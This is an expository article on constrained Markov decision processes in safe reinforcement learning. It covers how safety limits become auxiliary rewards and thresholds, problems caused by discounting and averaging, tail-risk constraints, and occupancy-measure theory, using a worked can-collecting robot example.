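# Constrained Markov decision processes for safe reinforcement learning, and feasibility with a tolerance

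## Markov decision processes and the constraints added to them

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. A decision-maker tries to maximize the average total of one quantity while keeping the average totals of others at or above set levels. Operations researchers developed the model for problems such as stock control and communication networks. Researchers later adopted it to state safety requirements in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the rewards its actions bring.

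The solution to a constrained Markov decision process is the best-performing behavior that its constraints permit. A program that must learn how its environment works from a limited number of trials can rarely be sure of meeting a constraint exactly. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022) observed in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* that most methods with proven efficiency therefore allow a small violation, up to a tolerance ε.

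### States, actions, rewards and policies

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes a system that moves from state to state in discrete steps. At each step, an agent observes the current state and picks an action. Transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state, and a reward function assigns a number to each pair of state and action. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so anything in the past that still matters for the future has to be part of the state.

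In the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2018), Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto give the example of a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. Its state is the charge of its battery, high or low. When the charge is high, it can search for cans or wait for people to bring them. When the charge is low, it can also go back to its base and recharge. Searching brings in more cans than waiting, but it drains the battery. If the battery runs flat, the robot gets a reward of −3 and somebody has to rescue it. It then starts again with a high charge.

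Sutton and Barto leave the other quantities as symbols. Suppose that the robot collects two cans on average in a period of searching and one in a period of waiting. A search begun on a high battery leaves it high with probability 0.8 and low otherwise, and a search begun on a low battery drains it completely with probability 0.1. The robot collects no cans when the battery runs flat, so the expected reward for searching on a low battery is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.5.

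A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action per state. The robot has six of these, since it has two choices on a high battery and three on a low one. Comparing them requires a single number for an endless stream of rewards. The usual device is a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, which multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t. The expected discounted total of a policy π is

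V_0(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t r_0(s_t, a_t) ],

where r_0 is the reward function, s_t and a_t are the state and action at step t, the sum runs from t = 0 without end, and E stands for the average over everything random. With γ = 0.9, a robot that always waits collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which comes to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

The table gives the totals for all six policies. Its last two columns show the expected number of rescues, discounted in the same way. We will later put a limit on this number.

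| On high / on low battery | V_0, starting high | V_0, starting low | Rescues, starting high | Rescues, starting low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| search / search | 17.57 | 16.22 | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| search / recharge | 16.95 | 15.25 | 0 | 0 |
| search / wait | 13.57 | 10.00 | 0 | 0 |
| wait / search | 10.00 | 12.63 | 0 | 0.53 |
| wait / wait | 10.00 | 10.00 | 0 | 0 |
| wait / recharge | 10.00 | 9.00 | 0 | 0 |

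### Without constraints, one policy is best from every start

Searching in both states gives the highest total whether the battery starts high or low. Every finite MDP (one with finitely many states and actions) likewise has a deterministic policy that is best from all starting states. In *Derman's book as inspiration*, Kallenberg (2013) states as a well-known fact that such a policy exists for both discounted totals and long-run averages.

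The reason lies in the Bellman optimality equation. Write v(s) for the highest expected discounted total that any policy can reach from state s. Then

v(s) = max over a of [ r_0(s, a) + γ Σ_s' P(s' | s, a) v(s') ],

where P(s' | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s' after action a in state s. In words, the best total from a state is the reward for the best first action plus the discounted best total from wherever that action leads. There is one such equation per state, and together they have exactly one solution. For the robot on a low battery, the bracket comes to 16.22 for searching, 15.81 for recharging and 15.59 for waiting.

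In each state, an optimal policy takes an action with the largest bracketed value in the equation. Choosing at random between actions gives an average of their bracketed values, which cannot exceed the largest, so randomness never helps. The equation also contains no starting state, so the best action for a robot with a low battery is the same whether it has been searching for an hour or began the day that way.

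### The constrained problem

Many tasks have more than one aim. The software of a self-driving car, for example, has to balance safety, efficiency and comfort, as the reinforcement learning theorist Csaba Szepesvári points out in the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020). The reward hypothesis is a conjecture, stated in Sutton and Barto's chapter, that maximising one expected sum of rewards can express everything people mean by goals and purposes. CMDPs depart from a narrow reading of that conjecture because they keep several reward functions separate and use them in different ways.

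Formally, a CMDP has the states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor of an ordinary MDP, and in addition:

- a main reward function r_0, which ranks the policies
- auxiliary reward functions r_1 to r_n, which restrict the policies
- a threshold θ_i for each auxiliary reward
- a fixed probability distribution μ over starting states

Let V_i(π) be the expected discounted total of r_i when the first state comes from μ and the agent follows π from then on. The problem is to

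maximise V_0(π) over all policies π, subject to V_i(π) ≥ θ_i for i = 1, …, n.

A policy is feasible if it meets all n inequalities. Exceeding a threshold by a wider margin does not improve a policy's rank, and a policy that misses even one threshold is infeasible, however much main reward it earns. With n = 0 the problem is an ordinary MDP. Szepesvári's definition also allows policies that depend on the whole history of states and actions, but he shows that for discounted totals any such policy can be replaced by one that depends only on the current state and has the same values V_0 to V_n.

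A limit on rescues turns the robot's task into a CMDP with one constraint. Suppose the office staff will accept an expected discounted total of at most 0.5 rescues. Searching on a low battery has a 0.1 chance of ending in a rescue, so the auxiliary reward r_1 is −0.1 for that action and 0 for everything else. The threshold is θ_1 = −0.5.

Whether a policy is allowed now depends on the starting state. If the robot starts on a high battery, searching in both states has V_1 = −0.49, which meets the threshold, so it remains the best policy. If the robot starts on a low battery, the same policy has V_1 = −0.76 and is not allowed. The best remaining deterministic policy is to search on a high battery and recharge on a low one, for a main total of 15.25. A policy that recharges only some of the time, at random, does better still. If a coin flip determines the starting state, searching in both states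 has V_1 = −0.62, the average of the two figures before rounding, and again misses the threshold.

A constrained problem generally has no policy that is best from every starting state, so its definition has to include the starting distribution μ. Kallenberg gives the same reason for fixing this distribution. The constraint applies to an expected total, measured from the start, so whether the policy can take a given risk later depends on how much of the permitted total it uses elsewhere. The Bellman equation treats each state separately and doesn't capture this dependence.

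### Costs and limits are the same thing with the sign reversed

Papers on safe reinforcement learning mostly state their constraints as upper limits on cost. In the usual version, given in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025), each kind of unsafe event or resource use has a cost function c_i, and the expected discounted total of that cost, J_i(π), may not exceed a limit d_i. *CSPO* (2026), which presents a learning algorithm for such problems, uses the same form with nonnegative costs.

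To translate between the two versions, set r_i = −c_i and θ_i = −d_i. Negating a quantity negates its expected total, so V_i(π) = −J_i(π). The condition J_i(π) ≤ d_i then holds exactly when V_i(π) ≥ θ_i. The same policies are therefore feasible in both versions, and the same policy is best because the main reward has not changed. The staff's limit of 0.5 rescues and the threshold of −0.5 express the same constraint.

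Some theorems, including those of Vaswani and colleagues, assume rewards between 0 and 1. If the costs are between 0 and 1, one can satisfy this assumption by setting r_i = 1 − c_i instead. A reward of 1 at every step has a discounted sum of 1/(1 − γ), so the threshold becomes 1/(1 − γ) − d_i, which is 10 − 0.5 = 9.5 for the robot. An upper and a lower bound on the same quantity can be written as two constraints, one on r_i and one on −r_i.

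The change of sign also affects the solution methods. Many algorithms replace the constraint with an extra term in the objective, weighted by a Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ 0. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the cost form, where this term is −λ(J_1(π) − d_1). In the lower-bound form of Vaswani and colleagues, it is λ(V_1(π) − θ_1). Substituting −V_1 for J_1 and −θ_1 for d_1 turns the first expression into the second, with the same λ.

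The notation in the literature is inconsistent and easy to misread. Vaswani and colleagues use c for a reward that has to stay high, while most of the safety literature uses it for a cost that has to stay low, so a "threshold" can be either a lower or an upper bound. From here on, every constraint has the lower-bound form V_i(π) ≥ θ_i, and a cost limit of d appears as a threshold of −d.

### Discounted, finite-horizon and average-reward versions

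The literature has three common ways of totalling the rewards, and the same inequalities apply to each.

- In the discounted version, the one defined above, the process never ends and later rewards count for less.
- In the finite-horizon version, which *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses, the process stops after H steps and V_i is the plain expected sum of the rewards up to then.
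- In the average-reward version, V_i is the long-run expected reward per step, the limit of the expected total over T steps divided by T.

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a rescue 50 steps ahead counts for about 0.5% as much as a rescue now, so a discounted limit hardly restrains what a policy does late in a long run. Wei, Li and Yang (2025) raise a similar concern about long-term performance under discounting and under a fixed horizon, so they study the average-reward version in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*. The theory for this version is less developed. They report the first bounds on the number of samples an algorithm needs when a simulator supplies sample transitions for any state and action. Vaswani and colleagues had obtained comparable bounds for the discounted version three years earlier.

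### From operations research to reinforcement learning

MDPs date from the 1950s. Feinberg and Shwartz, in *Handbook of Markov Decision Processes*, report that many experts regard Lloyd Shapley's 1953 paper on stochastic games as the first study of them, because a stochastic game with one player is an MDP. Richard Bellman developed dynamic programming, the method of solving such problems through equations like the one above, and Ronald Howard's 1960 book began the systematic study of MDPs. Until about the early 1980s, most research was on these equations and how to solve them. Classical dynamic programming needs a single suitable objective, and Feinberg and Shwartz note that it usually cannot be applied directly to problems with constraints.

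Linear programming, the maximisation of a linear function under linear inequalities, can handle constraints on an MDP. Several authors had written unconstrained MDPs as linear programs by 1960. Cyrus Derman's book *Finite State Markovian Decision Processes* (1970) covered constraints in its seventh chapter, "State-action frequencies and problems with constraints". Derman described a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. Expected rewards are linear in those frequencies, so a constraint on a second reward adds one linear inequality to the program.

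Kallenberg regards that chapter as the starting point for constrained MDPs. His example is stock-keeping, where a firm wants the lowest total cost while holding shortages below a given number. Derman had shown that, for long-run averages, a policy depending only on the current state is enough if the system always settles into a single group of recurring states. Arie Hordijk and Kallenberg solved the general case, in which the system may settle into one of several groups and the best policy may have to change over time. Discounted problems are easier, since a policy that depends only on the current state is always enough.

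Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) brought the theory together and is the work that the reinforcement learning literature now cites. Its publisher, Routledge, describes the motivating problem as a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput. These objectives are common in communication networks, and Altman also surveyed the uses of MDPs in that field in *Applications of Markov Decision Processes in Communication Networks*. The book covers finite and infinite state spaces, linear programs and Lagrange multipliers, with the control of a single queue as a worked example. Kushwaha and colleagues credit Altman with introducing the CMDP, but Derman's chapter is 29 years older, so it seems fairer to credit Altman with the unified treatment.

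Reinforcement learning adopted constraints of this kind gradually. In 2005, Peter Geibel and Fritz Wysotzki published work that limited the probability of reaching a failure state. Javier García and Fernando Fernández's 2015 survey of safe reinforcement learning divided approaches into four groups: constrained criteria, worst-case criteria, risk-sensitive criteria and others. Kushwaha and colleagues report that the constrained approach has since become the most common. Their survey covers a lot of newer work, including problems with several agents, but its underlying single-agent problem is still the one in Altman's book, in its cost form.

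## Writing a safety limit as an auxiliary reward and a threshold

People usually state a safety requirement in words, such as "the robot should not bump into people". To express it in a CMDP, a designer has to turn it into an auxiliary reward r_1, defined for every state and action, and a threshold θ_1 for the expected total of that reward. This means deciding which event to limit, what number to record at each step, how to add the numbers up, and how low the total may go.

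### From an unwanted event to a threshold

The state and action together have to show whether the event is happening. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. The events in these tasks are easy to detect: the robot enters a marked patch of floor, touches a vase, a pillar or a moving object, or presses the wrong button. If an event depends on the past, such as a motor overheating for the third time in a day, the state has to include the count.

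The simplest signal is −1 on every step in which the event occurs and 0 on all others. This is Safety Gym's default with the sign reversed. The penalty adds up over unsafe steps, so a robot that stands in a forbidden area for ten steps loses ten times as much as one that crosses it in one. If the designer records −1 only on entry, staying longer adds no penalty. The right choice depends on whether the harm grows with time.

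A signal can also cover near misses. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026), a robot incurs a cost when it comes within a danger distance of an obstacle, and the episode ends if it comes within a shorter collision distance. Near misses are more common than collisions, so a learning program gets more data about them, but the total then counts more than collisions. Ending the episode also stops further costs, so unless the collision itself carries a large cost, a robot that crashes on its third step could have a lower total cost than one that drives carefully for a thousand steps.

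Each kind of unwanted event can have its own auxiliary reward and threshold. Ray and colleagues instead combine all the kinds into one signal in their experiments. This is simpler, but it treats a step spent touching a vase and a step spent in a forbidden area as equally bad, and lets a policy do more of one if it does less of the other.

The right threshold depends on the horizon and the discount factor. Ray and colleagues use episodes of 1,000 steps, add up the costs without a discount, and set a limit of 25, which is a threshold of −25 on the auxiliary reward. The robot may therefore be unsafe in 2.5% of its steps on average. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same behaviour has a discounted total of about −0.025/(1 − 0.99) = −2.5. A designer who switched to the discounted total and kept the threshold at −25 would permit unsafe behaviour in a quarter of all steps.

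This mismatch can arise within a single experiment. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026), Tetteh and Fleming note that the implementations they test train their value functions on discounted totals, while the limit of 25 and the final evaluation use undiscounted totals.

The designer sets the threshold last, because its units depend on all the earlier choices. The threshold may be a number of unsafe steps per episode, a number of entries into unsafe states, or a probability.

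### A limit on the probability of failure

Suppose that a drone has to land, and that a crash ends the episode. The auxiliary reward is −1 on entering the crashed state and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. Every episode then has a safety total of −1 if the drone crashes and 0 if it doesn't. Writing p for the probability of a crash under policy π, the expected total is

V_1(π) = p × (−1) + (1 − p) × 0 = −p.

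The constraint V_1(π) ≥ −0.01 therefore holds exactly when the probability of a crash is at most 1%.

This construction comes from *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2005), which applied it to a tank that feeds a distillation column. The liquid level and the concentrations of two substances had to stay within set ranges for the whole run with a given probability. The simulation ended the run at the first violation and recorded a cost of 1, so this requirement became a limit on the expected total cost.

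This works only if the episode ends at the failure. If the process continues, the total is the number of failures, as with the can-collecting robot's rescues. Limiting the expected count is still safe, because Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) show in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the expected number of unsafe steps is never smaller than the probability of at least one. But it can rule out acceptable policies. If the limit is 0.01, a policy that fails in 0.5% of episodes is acceptable, but if it then spends ten steps in the unsafe state, its expected count is 0.05, five times the limit.

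A threshold of 0 forbids crashes, because the safety total is never positive and its average can be 0 only if the probability of a crash is 0. The tolerance ε is in the same units as the threshold, so an algorithm that is allowed to miss a threshold of −0.01 by 0.01 may return a policy that crashes in 2% of episodes.

With a discount factor below 1, a crash at step t contributes −γ^t instead of −1, so the threshold no longer directly gives the crash probability. The table shows the effect for γ = 0.99 and a threshold of −0.01, assuming all crashes happen at the same step.

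| Step of the crash | Weight of the crash | Highest crash probability that meets the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% |
| 100 | 0.366 | 2.7% |
| 300 | 0.049 | 20% |
| 459 or later | below 0.01 | 100% |

A drone that is certain to crash after 459 steps meets the limit. Kushwaha and colleagues write that the expected total is "essentially" the discounted probability of failure. That description seems fair only if failures come early or the discount factor is very close to 1.

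We can also interpret the discounted total by imagining that the run stops at random, with probability 1 − γ after each step. A crash at step t then comes before the stop with probability γ^t, so the discounted total is minus the probability of crashing before the stop. For γ = 0.99, the run lasts 100 steps on average, so a limit of this kind makes sense for a task of roughly that length.

If no run exceeds H steps, the designer can compensate for discounting by tightening the threshold. Every crash counts for at least γ^H, so a threshold of −0.01 × γ^H guarantees a crash probability of at most 1%. With H = 1,000 and γ = 0.999, the threshold is about −0.0037, which is workable. With γ = 0.99, it is about −0.0000004, which is too small to check with any realistic number of trials.

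Geibel and Wysotzki considered discounting the risk because their learning algorithm could oscillate between policies when they discounted only the reward. They suggested learning a policy with the discounted risk and then checking that its undiscounted risk is within the limit. In a small grid world with a risk limit of 13%, this gave the same policy as using the undiscounted risk throughout. This is only one example, but the check takes little computation and removes the problem in the table.

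### Limits compared with penalty weights

Another approach is to leave the problem unconstrained and instead subtract a penalty from the task reward for each unsafe event. Geibel and Wysotzki objected to this for a chemical plant that might explode. A large negative reward will generally make the best policy avoid explosions, but the remaining probability of an explosion is unknown. They also thought it inappropriate to combine the harm from an explosion and the plant's yield in a single figure when lives are at stake.

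Ray and colleagues make a more general case for separating safety from task reward. A designer who uses a penalty has to choose its weight before training, but cannot calculate the right weight from the desired level of safety. The agent learns unsafe behaviour if the weight is too small, and may learn nothing useful if it is too large.

The can-collecting robot shows the difficulty. Its reward already includes −3 for a rescue. Suppose the staff want at most 0.5 expected discounted rescues and add a further penalty w per rescue. If w is below about 1.27, the best policy is still to search in both states, which leads to 0.76 rescues starting from a low battery. If w is above 1.27, the best policy always recharges on a low battery and never needs a rescue. A policy with 0.5 rescues can be optimal only when these two policies tie, and then it is one of many optimal policies. The value of w at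 which they tie also depends on the rest of the problem. If a period of searching brought in three cans instead of two, it would rise to about 3.41, while the staff's limit would stay at 0.5.

The same problem occurs elsewhere in machine learning. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that a threshold has the units of the thing it limits, while a penalty weight has no meaning on its own. Their example is a neural network in which at least half the parameters must be zero. A systematic search for a suitable penalty weight took seven full training runs, while a method that used the constraint directly took one. They also point out that lowering a penalty weight can look like routine tuning, whereas lowering a safety standard stated as a threshold is visible to everyone. They concede that penalties may suit soft preferences better.

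Many constrained algorithms use weights internally but adjust them automatically. In Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm, the user chooses only the risk limit. The algorithm starts from the policy with the lowest risk and increases the weight on the task reward until the risk passes the limit.

Penalties can work better than these objections suggest. In *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2024) include the cost accumulated so far in the state and penalise only the episodes that exceed the limit. They prove that once the penalty is large enough, the best policy always meets the limit on expected cost. This makes tuning easier, since a designer can raise the penalty until the policy is safe. However, a very large penalty pushes the policy towards never exceeding the limit in any episode, which can be needlessly cautious.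 The method also doesn't remove the need for an explicit limit, which it uses to decide which episodes to penalise.

Ray and colleagues also object that even a well-chosen fixed penalty does nothing to keep the agent safe while it is still learning. They write that constraints solve this problem too, but this seems overstated. A CMDP defines which policies count as solutions. As they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper, it does not by itself describe how to satisfy the constraints during exploration.

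The main objection to constraints is that somebody still has to choose the safety signal and the threshold. If the designer gets either wrong, the agent can meet every constraint and still be unsafe, so on this view constraints only move the problem of specifying what people want. Ray and colleagues answer that the safety signal can be learned from people's judgments, as a reward can. They also conjecture that a learned prohibition would carry over between tasks better than a learned goal. For example, a rule against hitting people applies whatever a robot is building.

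The reply is stronger against the signal than against the threshold. People can debate a 1% limit on crashes before training and compare it with the measured crash rate afterwards, but anything omitted from the signal does not appear in the totals. For example, one Safety Gym task includes a vase that the robot can hit without any cost, so hitting it in every episode would add nothing to the robot's total cost.

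### What a limit on the expected total permits

Even with a good signal, a limit on an expected total allows very different distributions of cost across episodes. Suppose the cost limit is 25 per episode, so that θ_1 = −25. A steady policy incurs a cost of exactly 25 in every episode, while an erratic policy incurs no cost in 99% of episodes and 2,500 in the remaining 1%. The erratic policy's average cost is 0.01 × 2,500 = 25, so both policies are feasible, and if they earn the same task reward, they rank equally in the CMDP.

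*BCPPO* (2026) points out that a policy that costs L in 5% of episodes and nothing in the rest is feasible whenever 0.05 × L is within the limit. The task determines how large L can get. In Safety Gym, each of the 1,000 steps costs 0 or 1, so an episode can cost at most 1,000. With a limit of 25, the most extreme feasible policy costs 1,000 in 2.5% of episodes and nothing in the rest.

If costs are never negative, then by Markov's inequality an episode under a feasible policy costs x or more with probability at most 25/x. For example, at most 1% of episodes can cost 2,500 or more, and at most 10% can cost 250 or more. The erratic policy meets this bound exactly.

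Whether it is less safe than the steady policy depends on the harm. If the harm is wear on a machine or fuel burned, only the total over many episodes matters, so the average is the right thing to limit. Both policies accumulate about 250,000 units over 10,000 episodes. If 25 units are a scratch and 2,500 are a death, the average is clearly the wrong thing to limit.

Nothing in a standard learning algorithm favors one policy over the other. Tetteh and Fleming note that the usual Lagrangian method adjusts its penalty according to the gap between the average cost and the limit, and this gap is zero for both policies. Something similar happens with trained agents. In one of Tetteh and Fleming's tests, an algorithm's average cost was 19 per episode, but the worst tenth of its episodes averaged 139.

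### Limits on steps, single episodes and the worst episodes

Researchers have proposed several constraints that depend on more than the average. Let G_1 be the total of r_1 in a single episode, so that V_1 is the average of G_1. The steady policy has G_1 = −25 in every episode, while the erratic policy has G_1 = 0 or −2,500. Suppose each episode has 1,000 steps and both policies spread G_1 evenly over them. Then r_1 is −0.025 at every step under the steady policy, and −2.5 at every step of the erratic policy's bad episodes.

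The conditions in the table use "Pr" for probability. The limits for single steps are chosen for this example.

| Constraint | Exact condition | Steady policy | Erratic policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total | E[G_1] ≥ −25 | meets it | meets it |
| Expected value at every step | E[r_1(s_t, a_t)] ≥ −0.025 for every t | meets it | meets it |
| Almost-sure limit at every step | Pr(r_1(s_t, a_t) ≥ −1) = 1 for every t | meets it | fails |
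| Almost-sure limit on the total | Pr(G_1 ≥ −25) = 1 | meets it | fails |
| Chance constraint, 1% allowed | Pr(G_1 ≥ −25) ≥ 0.99 | meets it | meets it |
| Conditional value at risk, worst 10% | average of the lowest 10% of G_1 ≥ −25 | meets it | fails |

Wachi and colleagues distinguish between limits on each step's cost that hold on average and limits that hold with probability 1, or "almost surely". At any given step, the erratic policy has a 1% chance of incurring a cost of 2.5, which averages 0.025, so a limit on the expected cost of each step does not rule out the policy, just as a limit on the expected total does not. An almost-sure limit of 1 per step rules it out.

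Almost-sure step limits suit quantities that cause damage the first time they go too high. Kushwaha and colleagues list the torque on a robot's joints, the pressure in a chemical plant and the dose of a drug as examples. But these limits do not cap the total cost over many steps. A policy with a cost of 1 at every step satisfies a step limit of 1, yet its total cost reaches 1,000 over 1,000 steps.

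An **almost-sure limit on the total** requires every episode, apart from a set with probability zero, to keep its total cost within 25. Wachi and colleagues show that, when costs are never negative, this is equivalent to limiting the cost of each step to what is left of the budget at that point. The constraint excludes a policy that costs 26 once in a million episodes, and if chance can push the total above 25 under every policy, no policy is feasible. Wachi and colleagues note that constraints of this kind usually achieve more safety but lower reward.

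A **chance constraint** lets a small share δ of episodes exceed the limit. Lu and Yi (2026) state it for the discounted total in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, and the table has the undiscounted version. The erratic policy exceeds 25 in exactly 1% of episodes, so it passes with δ = 1% and fails with any smaller δ. The size of the excess doesn't matter. The policy would still pass if its bad episodes totaled 2.5 million, while a policy that always totaled 26 would fail.

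A chance constraint has the same form as the failure-probability example, with failure defined as the cost passing 25. If the state includes the remaining budget, the designer can give an auxiliary reward of −1 at the moment the budget runs out and set a threshold of −δ. The expected-total form can therefore express a chance constraint, but it requires a larger state. Lu and Yi use a similar idea in their method, which tracks a rounded remaining budget alongside the state and computes the probability of overspending step by step.

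**Conditional value at risk.** Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average outcome in the worst share α of episodes. In terms of G_1, it is

(1/α) ∫ q(u) du, with u running from 0 to α,

where q(u) is the u-quantile, the level that G_1 falls to or below with probability u. Tetteh and Fleming use the same definition for costs, with α = 10%, and call a policy "tail-safe" if the result is within the ordinary cost limit.

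For the erratic policy, the worst 10% of episodes consist of the 1% with a cost of 2,500 and another 9% with zero cost. Their average cost is 250, ten times the limit. According to *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026), the CVaR of a nonnegative cost is at most the mean divided by α, so 250 is the highest value possible with a mean of 25 and α = 0.1. Unlike a chance constraint, CVaR takes the size of the worst outcomes into account, but it still allows some episodes to exceed the limit. For example, a policy with a cost of 250 in 1% of episodes and zero in the rest would just satisfy the constraint.

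Definitions of CVaR vary between papers. In the robot navigation paper, α is the share of episodes outside the tail, so a level of 0.9 there corresponds to 0.1 here. Jiang and colleagues use "CVaR" for a constraint on the expected excess, which is the average amount by which an episode's cost exceeds the limit, counting episodes within the limit as zero. The expected excess is 0 for the steady policy and 0.01 × 2,475 = 24.75 for the erratic policy.

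**Limits after every history.** The constraints above apply to a whole episode or to its individual steps. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal, 2026) instead limits the expected discounted future cost after every history that the policy can reach. One of the paper's examples is a robot that arrives in a crowded area. The expected number of collisions from that point on can be high even if the average at the start of the run was acceptable.

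With a limit of 25 at every state and no discount, whether the erratic policy meets the limit would depend on how early a bad episode can be recognised. If the first few steps are enough, nearly all of the 2,500 is still to come at that point, and the policy exceeds the limit. If the whole cost came instead from a single action with a 1% chance of disaster, the expected cost before the action would be 25. The policy would then meet the limit, provided that r_1 records the action's average cost and not the disaster itself.

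Most of these constraints are harder to compute with than an expected total, which is partly why the expected total remains the usual choice. They can also be harder to check. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that the usual estimates of chance constraints and of CVaR break down when violations are rare. Tetteh and Fleming evaluate each trained policy on 100 episodes. The erratic policy would have no bad episodes in 100 with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. In that case, its estimated average cost and CVaR would both be zero.

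## The set of policies that satisfy the constraints

The feasible policy set of a CMDP contains every policy that meets all the constraints. It is the intersection of one set per constraint:

Π_F = {π : V_1(π) ≥ θ_1} ∩ … ∩ {π : V_n(π) ≥ θ_n}.

*CUP* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2022) defines the set in the same way, with a cost limit in place of each threshold. It also restricts the set to policies that a particular parameterised model can represent, as any method based on neural networks must.

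An extra constraint can only remove policies from the set, and a lower threshold can only add them. It is not clear from the definition what shape the set has or whether it is empty. Both are much easier to determine when a policy is described by how often it visits each state and takes each action there, instead of by its action probabilities.

### Averaging two feasible policies can break a limit

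In the earlier can-collecting example, suppose the robot starts on a low battery and the limit is 0.5 expected discounted rescues. Policy A always waits on a high battery, and on a low one it searches with probability 0.99 and otherwise recharges. Policy B always searches on a high battery, and on a low one it searches with probability 0.86 and otherwise recharges. Both are feasible, since A leads to 0.4998 expected discounted rescues and B to 0.4981.

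Averaging the two policies' action probabilities gives a policy that searches with probability 0.5 on a high battery and 0.925 on a low one. This policy leads to 0.516 rescues, which is over the limit. The feasible set is therefore not convex, since a straight line between two of its members can pass outside it.

This happens because V_1 is not a linear function of the action probabilities. Searching more on a high battery drains it more often, so the robot spends more time on a low battery, where each search carries a risk. Searching more at one battery level therefore increases the effect of searching more at the other.

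### Occupancy measures

The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted share of time that the policy spends on each pair of state and action:

x_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a).

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. If we again treat discounting as stopping the run at random, x_π(s, a) is the probability that the agent is in state s and takes action a at the last step.

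The expected total of any reward is a weighted sum of these shares:

V_i(π) = (1/(1 − γ)) Σ_{s,a} x_π(s, a) r_i(s, a).

The rewards r_i(s, a) are fixed numbers, so V_i is linear in x. For the robot, r_1 is −0.1 for searching on a low battery and 0 otherwise, and 1/(1 − γ) is 10, so V_1 = −x(low, search). Under the staff's limit, the robot may therefore spend at most half its discounted time searching on a low battery.

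The table shows the shares for the robot's deterministic policies when the robot starts on a low battery. A robot that waits on a low battery never leaves that state, so its choice on a high battery makes no difference. Two of the six policies therefore share a row.

| On high / on low battery | High, search | High, wait | Low, search | Low, wait | Low, recharge | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
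| search / search | 0.243 | 0 | 0.757 | 0 | 0 | no |
| wait / search | 0 | 0.474 | 0.526 | 0 | 0 | no |
| search / recharge | 0.763 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.237 | yes |
| wait / recharge | 0 | 0.900 | 0 | 0 | 0.100 | yes |
| either / wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | yes |

### The flow equations

Not every list of shares is possible. The robot cannot spend all its time searching on a high battery, because searching drains the battery. The time spent in a state has to match the starts there plus the arrivals from elsewhere, which gives one flow equation per state:

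Σ_a x(s, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σ_{s',a'} x(s', a') P(s | s', a').

For the robot's low-battery state, the equation is

x(low, search) + x(low, wait) + x(low, recharge) = 0.1 + 0.18 x(high, search) + 0.81 x(low, search) + 0.9 x(low, wait).

The 0.1 accounts for the start. The 0.18 is γ times the 0.2 chance that a search drains a high battery, and the last two terms cover steps that leave the battery low. Adding up the flow equations for all the states gives a total share of 1, so that condition needs no separate equation.

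Every occupancy measure satisfies these equations and has no negative entries. Conversely, any nonnegative solution x is the occupancy measure of the policy that takes action a in state s with probability x(s, a)/Σ_a' x(s, a'). The policy never visits states where that sum is zero, so its action probabilities there can be anything.

The possible occupancy measures therefore form a polytope, a bounded region with flat faces. The robot's five shares satisfy two equations, so its region is three-dimensional. It is a pyramid with a four-sided base, and its five corners are the five rows of the table. In general, the corners correspond to deterministic policies. *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with an absorbing state* (Piunovskiy and Zhang, 2024) extends this fact to a wide class of undiscounted problems with infinitely many states.

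Each constraint V_i(π) ≥ θ_i adds one linear inequality, which makes a flat cut through the region and keeps one side. The feasible set is what remains, so it is still a polytope. The limit on rescues removes two corners of the robot's pyramid and creates four new ones where the cut crosses an edge. At each new corner, when its battery is low, the robot chooses at random between searching and one other action.

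Averaging the occupancy measures of A and B is safe. If the robot flips a fair coin at the start and then follows A or B throughout, its occupancy measure is the average of the two, and its expected number of rescues is 0.499. A policy that depends only on the current state can have the same occupancy measure. Dividing the averaged shares as above gives this policy, which searches with probability 0.46 when the battery is high and 0.92 when it is low. The first probability is below 0.5 because A, which always waits when the battery is high, spends more time in that state than B does.

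### Why memory adds nothing to the expected totals

For any policy that uses the whole history, some stationary policy (one that depends only on the current state) has the same expected totals. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* proves this using occupancy measures.

Take any policy π and compute its occupancy measure x_π. The flow equations hold for it, because they rely only on the transition probabilities and not on how the agent chose its actions. Write x_π(s) for the total share of state s, and let the stationary policy π' take action a in state s with probability x_π(s, a)/x_π(s). Substituting this into the flow equations gives

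x_π(s) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σ_s' x_π(s') P_π'(s | s'),

where P_π'(s | s') is the probability of moving from s' to s under π'. This is a system of linear equations with one equation per state, and since γ is below 1, it has exactly one solution. The state shares of π' satisfy the same system, so they equal those of π. The two policies also divide each state's share among the actions in the same way, so all their shares agree, and with them all the totals V_0 to V_n.

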